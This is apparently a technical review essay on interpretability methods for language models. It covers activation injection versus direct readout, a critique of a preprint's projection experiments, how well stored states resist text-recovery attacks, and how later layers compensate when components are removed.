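Even correct code needs a control, because almost any large enough change will disturb the output. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tests whether models can report edits to their own internal states, and includes sham runs with no edit and runs with a random edit. Giving the random vector the same length as the real one isn't enough, because two equally long vectors can do very different amounts of damage. Ferrara tried to match the damage instead. This worked for one of the eight models and overshot for another, and the remaining six used random vectors of unit length.

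### States the remaining layers don't normally receive

The main weakness of injection is that an edited state may be unlike any that the earlier layers would produce. The remaining layers were not trained on such off-distribution states. Their predictions may get much worse even if the erased information was unimportant, or they may compensate so well that important information looks useless. In both cases, the measurement reflects both the loss of the information and the model's response to an off-distribution state.

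Zhang and Nanda saw signs of breakdown when they corrupted a prompt by adding large random noise to a key word's input vector instead of swapping the word for a similar one. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 Small should answer *Mary*. Three attention heads in this model copy a name to the output, and on clean prompts their attention to the right name averages 0.58. When the second *John* is replaced with *Mary*, the right answer becomes *John*, and the heads' attention switches to that name. With noise, their attention splits between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

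The disruption also reduced how much later injections could restore. When Zhang and Nanda put back clean values in a group of earlier heads that guide the name-copying ones, they restored the full logit difference after a word swap (1.04 on the scaled measure) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

The choice between noise and word swaps can also change conclusions about where a model processes facts. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the feed-forward networks around layer 16, but word swaps gave no clear peak. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and don't conclude that the noise results are false. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, word swaps gave the sharper peaks.

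Small edits are less likely to cause such trouble, but they may have too little effect to be informative. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studies areas in which small changes to a state barely change the output. The method takes the states A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last position, and injects mixtures of them:

h′ = A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1

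The paper then measures the distance between each run's final state and the final state of the clean run on the first prompt. In a stable region, this distance stays small as α rises from 0, and it grows once the mixture leaves the region. An edit that stays inside the region may therefore have almost no effect, even if a larger edit in the same direction would have a strong one. Testing several edit sizes helps distinguish such a direction from one that has no effect at any size.

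Garg and Beck ran a similar test with damaged prompts. They trained a small model only on intact number sequences, and it still got half its answers right when 40% of the numbers were damaged. So later layers can recover from some inputs that training never covered. This is only indirect evidence about injection, because an injected state may conflict with the states around it, whereas all the states in their test came from the same damaged prompt and were consistent with one another.

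To see how the output changes between a clean and a damaged state, they injected mixtures of the two at the last position and compared each result with a linear prediction based on the gradient at the clean state. The prediction was close for all prompts when the mixture was a quarter of the way to the damaged state. When they injected the full damaged state in the final layer, the prediction errors were about six to eight times larger on prompts where the model had failed than on prompts where it had recovered.

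Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention, saves computation by estimating the effects of many injections from gradients instead of running each one. These estimates should be most reliable for small edits. A projection that removes much of a state can be a large edit, so measuring its effect usually requires running the model.

### When an injection gives the right answer for the wrong reason

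An off-distribution state can also produce exactly the output that a researcher hoped for. Grant and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce states outside the normal range. The difference may be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate what they call hidden pathways, parts of the computation that play no role in normal use.

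*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) traces the problem to a 2023 paper by Makelov and colleagues, who built a concrete example using subspace patching, which is Bell's component substitution with the new values taken from another prompt. Three numbers are enough to show the basic idea.

Suppose every *yes* prompt gives the state (1, 0, 1) and every *no* prompt gives (−1, 0, −1). Later layers ignore the first number, and they compute

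logit of *yes* − logit of *no* = 4 × (second number) + 2 × (third number)

In normal use the second number is always 0, so the third number alone determines the answer. The logit difference is 2 for a *yes* prompt, which gives *yes* a probability of 88%, and −2 for a *no* prompt, which gives *yes* a probability of 12%.

The direction (1, 1, 0) doesn't involve the third number. The *yes* state's projection onto it is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the *no* state's is (−0.5, −0.5, 0). Substituting the second projection for the first turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, −1, 1). The logit difference becomes −4 + 2 = −2, so the probability of *yes* falls from 88% to 12%, exactly as if the prompt had changed. The patch makes the direction appear to carry the answer because it uses a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which does. The second number is the same for both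 prompts, and no prompt produces the value of −1 that the patch gives it.

Substituting along the direction (1, 0, 1) produces the same switch legitimately, because it turns the *yes* state into a real *no* state. This direction also includes the first number, which the later layers ignore, so a result isn't necessarily misleading just because the direction has an ignored part. Setting the first number to zero distinguishes the two directions, because (0, 1, 0) has no effect while (0, 0, 1) still switches the answer.

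In a real model, it is much harder to know which part to leave out. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that nobody has a list of which successful injections succeeded for the right reason, so a test can't be checked against known answers. Wu and colleagues published a reply to Makelov and colleagues that disputed how often such constructions arise in practice. How much the problem matters therefore depends partly on how the researcher chose the direction. A program that searches for directions with a desired effect on the output would score (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) equally.

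Grant and colleagues propose training such searches to keep the edited states close to natural ones. They have tried this only in simple settings, and the training discourages harmless departures from natural states along with misleading ones. They say they have no general method for telling the two apart.

Still, a direction from which one can read information may not change the model's output when injected. Wu and colleagues show this with *pyvene* on Pythia-6.9B, using short sentences in which a name determines whether *he* or *she* follows. A linear classifier could read the gender perfectly from almost every component and position they tested, but trained injections changed the pronoun at far fewer of them.

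### Advice from the practice guides

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones of the same token length, because both prompts then produce states that could occur in normal use. They would use noise only when no suitable replacement exists. They prefer to measure the effect by logit difference and generally advise against using probability.

They also recommend injecting at one layer before injecting at several. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a block of neighbouring layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The block's effect may come from interactions between layers, so it doesn't show that any single layer matters much.

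They also suggest corrupting different words in turn. In the sentences about John and Mary, changing the second *John* missed most of the heads that copy names, while changing the two earlier names revealed all three with almost every method. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and swapped in only one direction, from clean runs into corrupted ones.

Heimersheim and Nanda give similar advice, based on their own experience with the technique. In most situations, they would inject states from another prompt instead of zeros or means. They suggest starting with whole layer states, moving to smaller components later, and using several prompts and metrics. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

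A projection can't satisfy all of this advice because it erases directions without replacing them. If the missing values are filled in from another prompt, each part comes from a real state, but the combination may still be unnatural. In the three-number example, both prompts produced real states, but the patch combined them into an impossible one.

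## One projection experiment and its dependence on the measurement

The main experiment in Bell's May 2026 preprint uses a projection of this kind. Bell takes the state halfway up the model at the last token of a text, keeps part of it, and records how far the next-token distribution moves. Newer models and GPT-2 give opposite results. Bell measured these results by injection but argues only from theory that direct readout would have hidden the difference, and parts of that argument don't hold up.

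### Splitting a state by sensitivity

Bell starts with a set of calibration texts. For each one, the gradient g of the prediction loss with respect to h points in the direction in which a small change to h would raise the loss fastest. For a direction v of length one, the average of (g · v)² over the texts measures how sensitive the loss is to small pushes along v:

sensitivity along v = (1/n) × sum over n texts of (g · v)²

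Bell picks the most sensitive direction, then the most sensitive direction perpendicular to it, and so on until there are k of them. (In the language of linear algebra, these are the top k eigenvectors of the gradient covariance.) P_B keeps the part of the state in those k directions, and P_I keeps the rest:

h = P_B h + P_I h

The letters stand for "behavior" and "identity", but "behavior" is misleading because, as Bell points out, a model can be sensitive to small changes along a direction without storing its prediction there.

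For a small change δ to the state, the expected effect on the output is roughly

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix of sensitivities that Bell estimates from the gradients. Keeping P_I h means subtracting P_B h, a change that lies entirely in the most sensitive directions. The formula therefore suggests that keeping P_I should be costly.

### What the injections showed

The projection barely changed the newer models' output. The table gives the median KL from the clean output with k = 128, along with each model's width and the number of texts Bell used to find the sensitive directions.

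| Model | Width | Calibration texts | KL, keeping P_B | KL, keeping P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2,000 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 2,000 | 4.03 | 6.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2,000 | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 3.77 | 0.013 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 2,000 | 1.44 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
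| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 10.54 | 0.201 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 8.85 | 0.058 |

In the three GPT-2 models, by contrast, both projections do serious damage, and keeping P_I does more.

Bell also swapped components between 25 pairs of unrelated texts in Mistral-7B. Replacing text A's P_B component with text B's left the prediction 0.03 nats from A's original prediction. Replacing A's P_I component with B's left it 5.91 nats from A's original prediction and 0.59 nats from B's. Bell concludes that the content behind the prediction is in P_I.

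That is probably true, but P_I is also nearly the whole state. In Mistral-7B it has 3,968 directions and P_B has 128, so P_I would probably hold most of the content however the 128 were chosen. The table lacks two controls that would help. Keeping only 128 random directions would show whether P_B is unusually bad at preserving the output, and erasing 128 random directions would show whether P_B is unusually safe to erase.

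### GPT-2 Small at four sizes

Bell reports the first of these controls for GPT-2 Small. The table shows the KL at layer 6, then the share of texts on which the top token stays the same.

| k | KL, P_B | KL, P_I | KL, k random directions | Same top token, P_B | Same top token, P_I | Same top token, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.18 | 2.28 | 10.72 | 4.1% | 29.9% | 5.7% |
| 64 | 3.78 | 3.61 | 6.92 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 4.3% |
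| 128 | 2.97 | 5.85 | 6.34 | 19.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 256 | 2.23 | 8.74 | 8.11 | 31.2% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

P_B preserves the output much better than the same number of random directions, so in this model the sensitive directions do hold something useful. The P_I column points the same way. At k = 256, P_I still has 512 directions, yet keeping them costs more than keeping 256 random ones. (This is one of two exceptions to Bell's statement that random directions always do worse than both projections. The other is top-token agreement at k = 32, where they narrowly beat P_B.)

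In the random column, going from 128 to 256 directions raises the KL from 6.34 to 8.11, even though more of the original state survives. Perhaps the larger fragment disturbs the remaining layers more, or this particular random choice was unlucky.

The reversal on GPT-2 depends on k. With k = 32, GPT-2 Small gives the same ordering as Mistral-7B, and the ordering reverses somewhere between k = 64 and k = 128. Setting k to 128 for every model removes 17% of the directions in GPT-2 Small, 8% in GPT-2 XL, 6% in TinyLlama and 3% in Mistral-7B. All three GPT-2 models in the main comparison lose a larger share than any of the newer models.

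This may explain some of the difference in sign, but it can't explain the difference in size. In GPT-2 Medium, a k of 64 removes the same 6% as in TinyLlama, but keeping P_I then raises the loss by 2.21 nats, against 0.006 in TinyLlama. Bell suggests that the newer models recover better because of their architecture and longer training.

### Whether P_B really contains the sensitive directions

Bell reports a check that raises a more basic problem. For each of the three largest models, Bell split 400 new texts into two halves and found the 128 most sensitive directions separately in each. Each set of directions accounted for about 99% of the total squared gradient in its own half, but only 5 to 7% in the other.

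A random set of 128 directions would capture about 3% in Mistral-7B and 2.5% in the two 14-billion-parameter models. On new text, the directions that Bell found therefore capture only two to two and a half times as much as random ones. 200 texts give at most 200 independent gradients, and if some are much larger than others, 128 directions can cover nearly all of that sample without describing the model's sensitivity in general.

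This offers a simple explanation for why keeping P_I raises KL surprisingly little in these models. Bell measures KL on texts that were not used for calibration. If P_B contains only 5 to 7% of the sensitivity on such texts, erasing it leaves nearly all the sensitive directions intact. Bell instead attributes the result to later layers recovering from the edit, and both explanations may be partly right. But if P_B mostly missed the models' most sensitive directions, the experiment can't show that the models tolerate losing them.

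The smaller models are harder to judge because the check didn't cover them. Bell says that finding stable directions requires far more calibration texts than the state has entries. Every GPT-2 model in the first table had more texts than entries, though never far more, and every newer model had fewer. So Bell had the best chance of finding the right directions in the models where erasing P_B hurts most. The number of texts per entry seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because GPT-2 XL had 1.25 and TinyLlama had 0.98, a small difference compared with the gap in P_I damage, which was 7.01 nats for GPT-2 XL and 0.006 for TinyLlama.

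### Would direct readout favour P_I?

Bell argues that direct readout must give a smaller KL for P_I in any model whenever k is much smaller than the width d. P_I keeps nearly all the directions, so P_I h should point in almost the same direction as h. The final norm removes differences in length, so the logits should barely change. P_B h points in a different direction, and the norm scales it up, which produces a confident, wrong prediction.

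The appendix with this argument gives no direct-readout measurements, and according to Bell, every measurement in the main text uses injection. The claim therefore depends on the argument alone, and two of the argument's steps can fail.

The first is the step from the number of directions to the direction of the vector. The cosine between h and P_I h, which equals 1 when they point the same way, is

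cos(h, P_I h) = |P_I h| / |h| = √(1 − |P_B h|² / |h|²)

The cosine between h and h − P_B h depends on the share of h's squared length that lies in the subspace P_B projects onto. If h pointed in a random direction, that share would average k/d. For k = 128, this cosine would then be about 0.98 in Mistral-7B and 0.91 in GPT-2 Small, and the cosine between h and P_B h would be about 0.18 and 0.41, respectively.

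Belrose and colleagues found that a few entries of real states can be enormous, so these states don't point in random directions. For example, if the states are (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3) and P_B keeps only the first entry, P_I keeps two of the three directions but only 5% of each state's length. The cosine between P_I h and h is then 0.05.

Bell says that most of the state's length lies in P_I when k is small, but the supporting tables measure distances between states. In GPT-2 Small, P_I keeps 92% of the distance between nearby states at k = 128. Distances can't show how much of a state's length lies in P_I, because anything the states share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, P_I keeps 100% of the distance between the two states.

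The premise plausibly holds near the top of a model. Stretching the last state h doesn't change the output, so the gradient there has no component along h. The sensitive directions should therefore tend to have little overlap with any large component that all the states share. The premise is less certain in the middle of the model because the remaining layers respond to the state's length.

The second step, from a high cosine to a small KL, can also fail. Suppose the remaining layers add nothing, *yes* prompts give the state (3, 1) and *no* prompts give (3, −1). The final norm is RMSNorm, and the logit of *yes* minus the logit of *no* is ten times the second entry after normalisation. The second entry is the more sensitive direction, so with k = 1 it becomes P_B. For a *yes* prompt, the readouts are:

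| State | Cosine with h | Probability of *yes* | KL from the clean readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = (3, 1) | 1 | 98.9% | 0 |
| P_I h = (3, 0) | 0.95 | 50% | 0.63 |
| P_B h = (0, 1) | 0.32 | over 99.99% | 0.10 |

P_I h points almost the same way as h, but it lacks the only entry that distinguishes the two answers. Spreading the first entry over a thousand entries with the same total length, and rescaling the logit weight to match, would give the same results, but P_B would then be one direction out of 1,001. So a small k doesn't guarantee the sign that Bell predicts.

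The prediction may still hold for most real models. Bell reports a relevant result at layer 11, the final layer of GPT-2 Small, where keeping P_I degrades the model's performance less than keeping P_B until k reaches about 220, more than a quarter of the width. If the hook edited that layer's output, no layers remained, so the injection was also a direct readout and the result would support the predicted sign up to that k. If the hook edited the layer's input, one layer still ran. Either way, the result is only weak evidence about a direct readout from the middle of the model.

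### Which clean distribution to compare with

Any test of the prediction also needs a reference distribution for the KL. With injection, the model's output is the clear choice, because putting h back unchanged reproduces it. With direct readout, the reference could be either the model's real output or the direct readout of the unedited h. Bell doesn't specify which of these "the clean distribution" means, but the argument only works for the direct readout of the unedited h. If P_I h and h point in nearly the same direction, their readouts should be similar, but both could still be far from the model's output.

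The choice can reverse the result, as it did earlier for the two edits to the state (2, 1). Suppose the model's real output gives *Rome* 20% and *Paris* 80%, but the direct readout gives *Rome* 90% for h, 88% for P_I h, and 30% for P_B h.

| Reference | KL, keeping P_I | KL, keeping P_B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct readout of h | 0.002 | 0.79 |
| Model's real output | 1.22 | 0.03 |

P_I preserves the readout almost perfectly, including its error. P_B changes the readout a great deal and happens to bring it close to the real output. For any reference distribution, the difference between the two costs is

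KL for P_I − KL for P_B = sum over tokens v of reference(v) × ln(readout of P_B h at v / readout of P_I h at v)

The logarithms are the same for both references, and only the weights on them change. The sign can therefore flip when the clean readout and the real output favour different tokens, as they often do in a model's middle layers.

If a study reports both figures and the KL divergence between the two references, readers can separate the effect of the projection from the error the readout already had.

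### Where the two procedures would actually disagree

Bell predicts that direct readout always favours P_I at k = 128. If that is right, the two procedures would disagree only on the three GPT-2 models, because injection also favours P_I in all six newer models in the first table. Bell's argument therefore doesn't support the statement that claims measured by direct readout "would flip for every model, modern or legacy".

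A similar problem affects an earlier measurement that Bell tries to explain. In GPT-2 Medium, at layer 12 with k = 64, keeping P_B did more harm than keeping P_I, which seemed to contradict the results for the other GPT-2 models. Bell suggests three possible reasons: the smaller k, storing the projected state at 8-bit precision, and perhaps using direct readout instead of injection. Bell adds that a mismatch between the procedures would be enough to flip the sign of the difference.

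But the smaller k is enough by itself to produce the supposedly anomalous order. In GPT-2 Small at k = 64, the penalty is 3.78 nats for keeping P_B and 3.61 nats for keeping P_I. These figures come from full-precision projections, and the k = 128 row of the same table matches the injection results in Bell's main comparison.

Bell also gives full-precision results for GPT-2 Medium. At k = 64, projection raises the loss by 6.11 nats with P_B and 2.21 with P_I, so the order doesn't depend on 8-bit storage. At k = 256 the increases are 4.25 and 4.99, so the order reverses as k grows, as it does in GPT-2 Small. With the unprojected state, the perplexity in this test equals the model's baseline of 90.4, as it should with injection.

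A direct readout could still have produced the earlier result, but these figures can be explained without one. Bell is right to warn that the two procedures can disagree, as they do even in the two-token models, but the GPT-2 Medium result isn't good evidence for this.

### Effects on the output and leaks from a stored state

Bell recommends injection for any claim about leakage or defence, arguing that a real attacker sees the model's output and not a direct readout of a middle layer. Injection is the right way to measure how much the user's results suffer when a service edits a state or adds noise to it and then continues the run.

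An attacker who obtains the stored state doesn't have to run the remaining layers or apply the unembedding. The attacker could, for example, compute the states for many candidate texts and look for the closest match, as Bell's own retrieval attack does. *Hidden No More*, a paper on privacy when outside companies run language models, describes a method that recovers prompts almost perfectly from the layer states of several open-weight models. It also reports that the attack still works against various defences that add noise to the states or shuffle them.

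Bell's results show that the effect of noise on the output is a poor measure of this risk. In Mistral-7B, adding equally strong noise in every direction moved the output by 7.12 nats, enough to ruin most predictions, but an attacker comparing plain distances still picked the right text from about 500 candidates 94% of the time. Noise concentrated in 128 chosen directions had nearly the same effect on the output, at 7.05 nats, but cut the attacker's success to 7%. Bell then kept the same noise, with the same effect on the output, and told the attacker which directions contained it. Success rose to 100% because the attacker could ignore those directions and compare the rest of the state, which was untouched.

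Keeping the P_I projection in Mistral-7B barely affects the output and preserves over 93% of the distance between nearby states, so it offers little privacy. Keeping the P_B projection ruins the output, but the stored vector may still differ between texts, which could be enough to identify them.

Testing for leakage requires trying to recover the text from the state itself. Bell trained a network to reconstruct 32-token texts from GPT-2 Small's layer-6 states, one state per token, and it recovered 94% of the texts exactly. When Bell added equally strong noise to every entry of the states, a network trained on these noisy states still recovered 23%. When Bell instead added more noise to the entries to which the loss was less sensitive, exact recovery fell to zero.

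## How later layers separate direct from total effects

When an edit barely changes the output, either the output doesn't depend on what the edit removed or later layers have made up for the loss. It's hard to tell which from Bell's projections, because each one removes many things at once. Other researchers have removed single components and tracked how the later ones respond.

A component is any part of the model that adds a vector to the state, such as an attention head, a feed-forward network or a single neuron within one. The last layer's state is the sum of all these vectors and the input token's embedding.

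### The two effects of one component

Let c_i be the output of component i at the position where the model predicts the next token. Let σ be the root mean square of the last state, and G the norm's learned gain. In a model with RMSNorm,

logits = U G (embedding + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n) / σ

With σ fixed, this is a plain sum, and component i contributes U G c_i / σ to it. Researchers call the calculation of this contribution *direct logit attribution*. It is a direct readout of one component's output, using the scale from the clean run. (LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean fits the same scheme, because it is also linear.)

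Now replace c_i with another vector c_i′ and hold σ and every other component at their clean values. Everything else cancels in the subtraction:

direct effect = U G (c_i′ − c_i) / σ

If c_i′ is zero, the direct effect is the negative of the component's contribution. Direct logit attribution therefore gives the amount each logit would lose if the component were removed and everything else stayed fixed.

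The total effect includes how later layers respond to the change. To measure it, one replaces the component's output with c_i′ in the forward pass, runs the remaining layers and subtracts the clean logits from the new ones. This is full-forward injection applied to a component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) derives this correspondence and the one between the direct effect and direct readout.

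The difference between the two effects measures how much the rest of the model made up for the change:

compensation = total effect − direct effect

If removing an attention head has a direct effect of −0.5 on the correct token's logit but a total effect of −0.2, the rest of the model restored 0.3.

In the earlier model with the tokens *yes* and *no*, the remaining layer can completely cancel a component's direct effect. Suppose one component wrote the 2 in the state (2, 1), and the layer adds that 2 to the second coordinate. Removing the component while holding the layer's update at its clean value lowers the *yes* logit by 2 and leaves the *no* logit unchanged. If the layer's update is recomputed, the *no* logit also falls by 2. The direct effect on the *yes* logit minus the *no* logit is therefore −2, the total effect is 0 and the compensation is 2.

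### Why a layer's readout is not a sum of direct effects

The direct readout of a layer state differs from the combined contributions of all the components up to that layer because the readout divides by the intermediate state's own root mean square instead of the last state's. The *Rome* and *Paris* model, in which the remaining layer adds (5, 0) to the state (3, 4), shows the difference. Each pair gives the logit of *Rome*, then *Paris*.

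| Vector | Logits at its own scale | Logits at the last state's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Measured state, (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.47, 0.63) |
| Remaining layer's update, (5, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (0.79, 0) |
| Sum of the two | (2.26, 1.13) | (1.26, 0.63) |

The model's real logits are (1.26, 0.63), and only the last column sums to them. Within each row, *Rome* and *Paris* rank in the same order at either scale, but their probabilities differ. When a readout changes from one layer to the next, part of the change comes from what the layer added and part from rescaling what was already there.

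### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention layer and feed-forward network, they replaced the output at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts, measured the effect on the logit of the model's top token, and averaged the results.

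For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a component was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removal takes away the component's own contribution and may also break later components that rely on it. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later component's direct contribution before and after each removal. In one example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, and the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward networks that had lowered the top token's logit in the clean run now lowered it less. The name "Hydra effect" refers to the attention response, in which other heads grow in importance after one set is cut off.

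Compensation was most predictable at attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from feed-forward networks suppressing the logit less, and little came from attention layers contributing more. The earliest layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as expected of components that mainly provide input to later ones.

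Some researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found them in a model trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general explanation.

### Erasure and self-repair

Two toy models from the same paper show how different mechanisms can produce identical effects. An early component outputs x, which equals the input u in the clean run. A later component adds f, and the output is y = x + f. In the erasure model, f is always −x. In the self-repair model, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and u otherwise. With an input of 3, removing the early component sets x to 0:

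| Model | f, clean run | y, clean run | f, after removal | y, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the early component has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of 0 in both models. However, the early component supplies the whole clean output in the self-repair model, while its contribution never reaches the output in the erasure model. The later component's contribution in the clean run distinguishes the two, since it is −3 in the erasure model and 0 in the self-repair model.

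In real models, erasure is often partial. If a later component cancels 70% of an earlier one's contribution, removing the earlier one changes the output by only the remaining 30%, because the cancellation disappears too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this loss of cancellation "anti-erasure" and count it as a kind of self-repair. This broader use of "self-repair" is now common, so the term doesn't necessarily mean that an idle backup took over.

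### A case in which readout and intervention agree

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 32. It measures direct effects with *path patching*, which replaces a component's output only along chosen paths.

The feed-forward network in layer 10, for example, affects the output both directly and through layer 11. An ordinary injection changes the signal along both routes. Path patching can send a replacement for the network's output straight to the final norm and unembedding while layer 11 still receives the clean output. The replacements were computed on the same sentences with the start year changed to end in 01.

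In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues compared these direct effects with logit-lens readouts of the most important neurons in layer 10's network. Across start years and possible end years, the two methods gave nearly the same patterns and differed only in magnitude. The patterns matched because both methods measure only the direct route to the logits. The magnitudes could differ because the readout left out the norm, and because path patching subtracts the neuron's contribution on the 01 prompts, which need not be zero.

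The agreement between the two methods supports using the readout, which takes less compute, to estimate direct effects in this setting. It doesn't show how layer 11's output would change if the neurons were missing, because neither method allows that output to change.

A component's direct effect also doesn't necessarily reveal its function. When Hanna and colleagues unembedded the outputs of some attention heads, the top token was the start year itself, such as 32, which is a wrong answer. They conclude that these heads pass the start year to later feed-forward networks, which then raise the logits of larger numbers. The heads therefore contribute to the right answer mainly through an indirect effect.

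### How the final norm contributes

Compensation can occur even when no later component responds. Removing a component usually changes the length of the last state, and the final norm then rescales all the other contributions. For a component with nothing after it except the norm, Rushing and Nanda derive

total effect = (σ/σ′ − 1) × clean logit + (σ/σ′) × direct effect

where σ′ is the scale after the removal. Suppose the right token's clean logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the removal shrinks the scale so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The total effect is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has restored 0.19, or 38% of the loss, because it also amplifies the 9.5 logits that come from elsewhere.

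The state tends to shrink when a head's output is removed because that output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the state. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, 99% when they used its average, and 100% when they used zeros. Replacing another head's output with zeros sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the original output had directly increased that logit.

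The norm restored about 30% of the direct effect on average across heads in many layers. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough, partly because they had to clip extreme values to between 0 and 100%. They also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the worked example, the norm restores 38% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that later layers compensate for the removal of even a single attention head on ordinary text, in several model families. The amount of this self-repair varied a great deal from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect lost by removing the head. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which ones varied by token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

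### A contribution that later heads erase

Erasure can also make direct logit attribution misleading without any removal. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They tracked how much of the vector b written by one first-layer head was still present in a later state a:

projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

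The ratio was about 1 after the first head wrote its output, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote vectors pointing opposite to the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the values those six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So the six heads wrote the opposing vectors in response to the first head's output.

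Direct logit attribution still credits the first head with its full contribution. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this contribution favours *bottom* over *top*. But the head was evidently not using the context to work out where the object was, because its attributed contribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text instead. The same happened on three other prompts chosen to expose the problem, while the other heads they tested lost much of their apparent contribution.

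The example concerns one head in a very small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for one token averages out, and using activation patching alongside attribution.

### Idle backups or standing opposition

Researchers have more recently tested whether compensating components are idle until something fails or already active in the clean run. The standard test case is again GPT-2 Small completing sentences about John and Mary, where the correct answer is *Mary*. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads that copy the name lowers the correct name's 2.57-logit lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits. Removing these three together with eight backup heads identified in earlier research does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

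Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can't always reveal a backup. In McGrath's self-repair model, for example, the later component outputs 0 in the clean run and removing it changes nothing, so by these measures it looks the same as a component that is never used. Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's total effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

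The result depended on which heads they removed first. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave an average AUROC of only 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise finds that compensation in a vision model depends on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that supposed backups are counterweights that already oppose the signal before it is removed. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They adjusted these neurons' signal in steps from its clean value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of only deleting it.

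Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had contributions that changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. For 52 of these, the contribution to the right verdict rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the response at two settings in between. The norm explained at most 4.5% of the response checked. This need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because exchanging a signal for its opposite doesn't have to shorten the state.

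However, a straight line doesn't show that a component was active in the clean run. Suppose the later component in the toy model outputs 3 − x. It contributes nothing when x is 3 and 3 when x is removed, so it is an idle backup even though its response is linear. To show standing opposition, the clean contribution must also be negative. It was negative in the main example Ahmad and colleagues give for each model. In Qwen2.5-7B, a neuron's contribution went from −5.7 in the clean run to +8.7 as they weakened and then reversed the signal. This supports standing opposition for these neurons, but only on one true-or-false task. The backup heads in GPT-2 may be idle only on certain prompts, since Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in other text.

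Both kinds of response can occur together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the compensation after removing name-copying heads into three parts:

output loss = direct loss − released suppression − backup response − norm term

Released suppression comes from heads that lower the correct name's logit in the clean run and lower it less after the removal. The backup response is the net change in all other components. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response and the rest from the norm.

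Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model ended about 0.05 logits above its clean value, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended about 0.38 below. In the clean run, the suppressing heads subtracted 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so reducing that suppression could restore much more in the small model.

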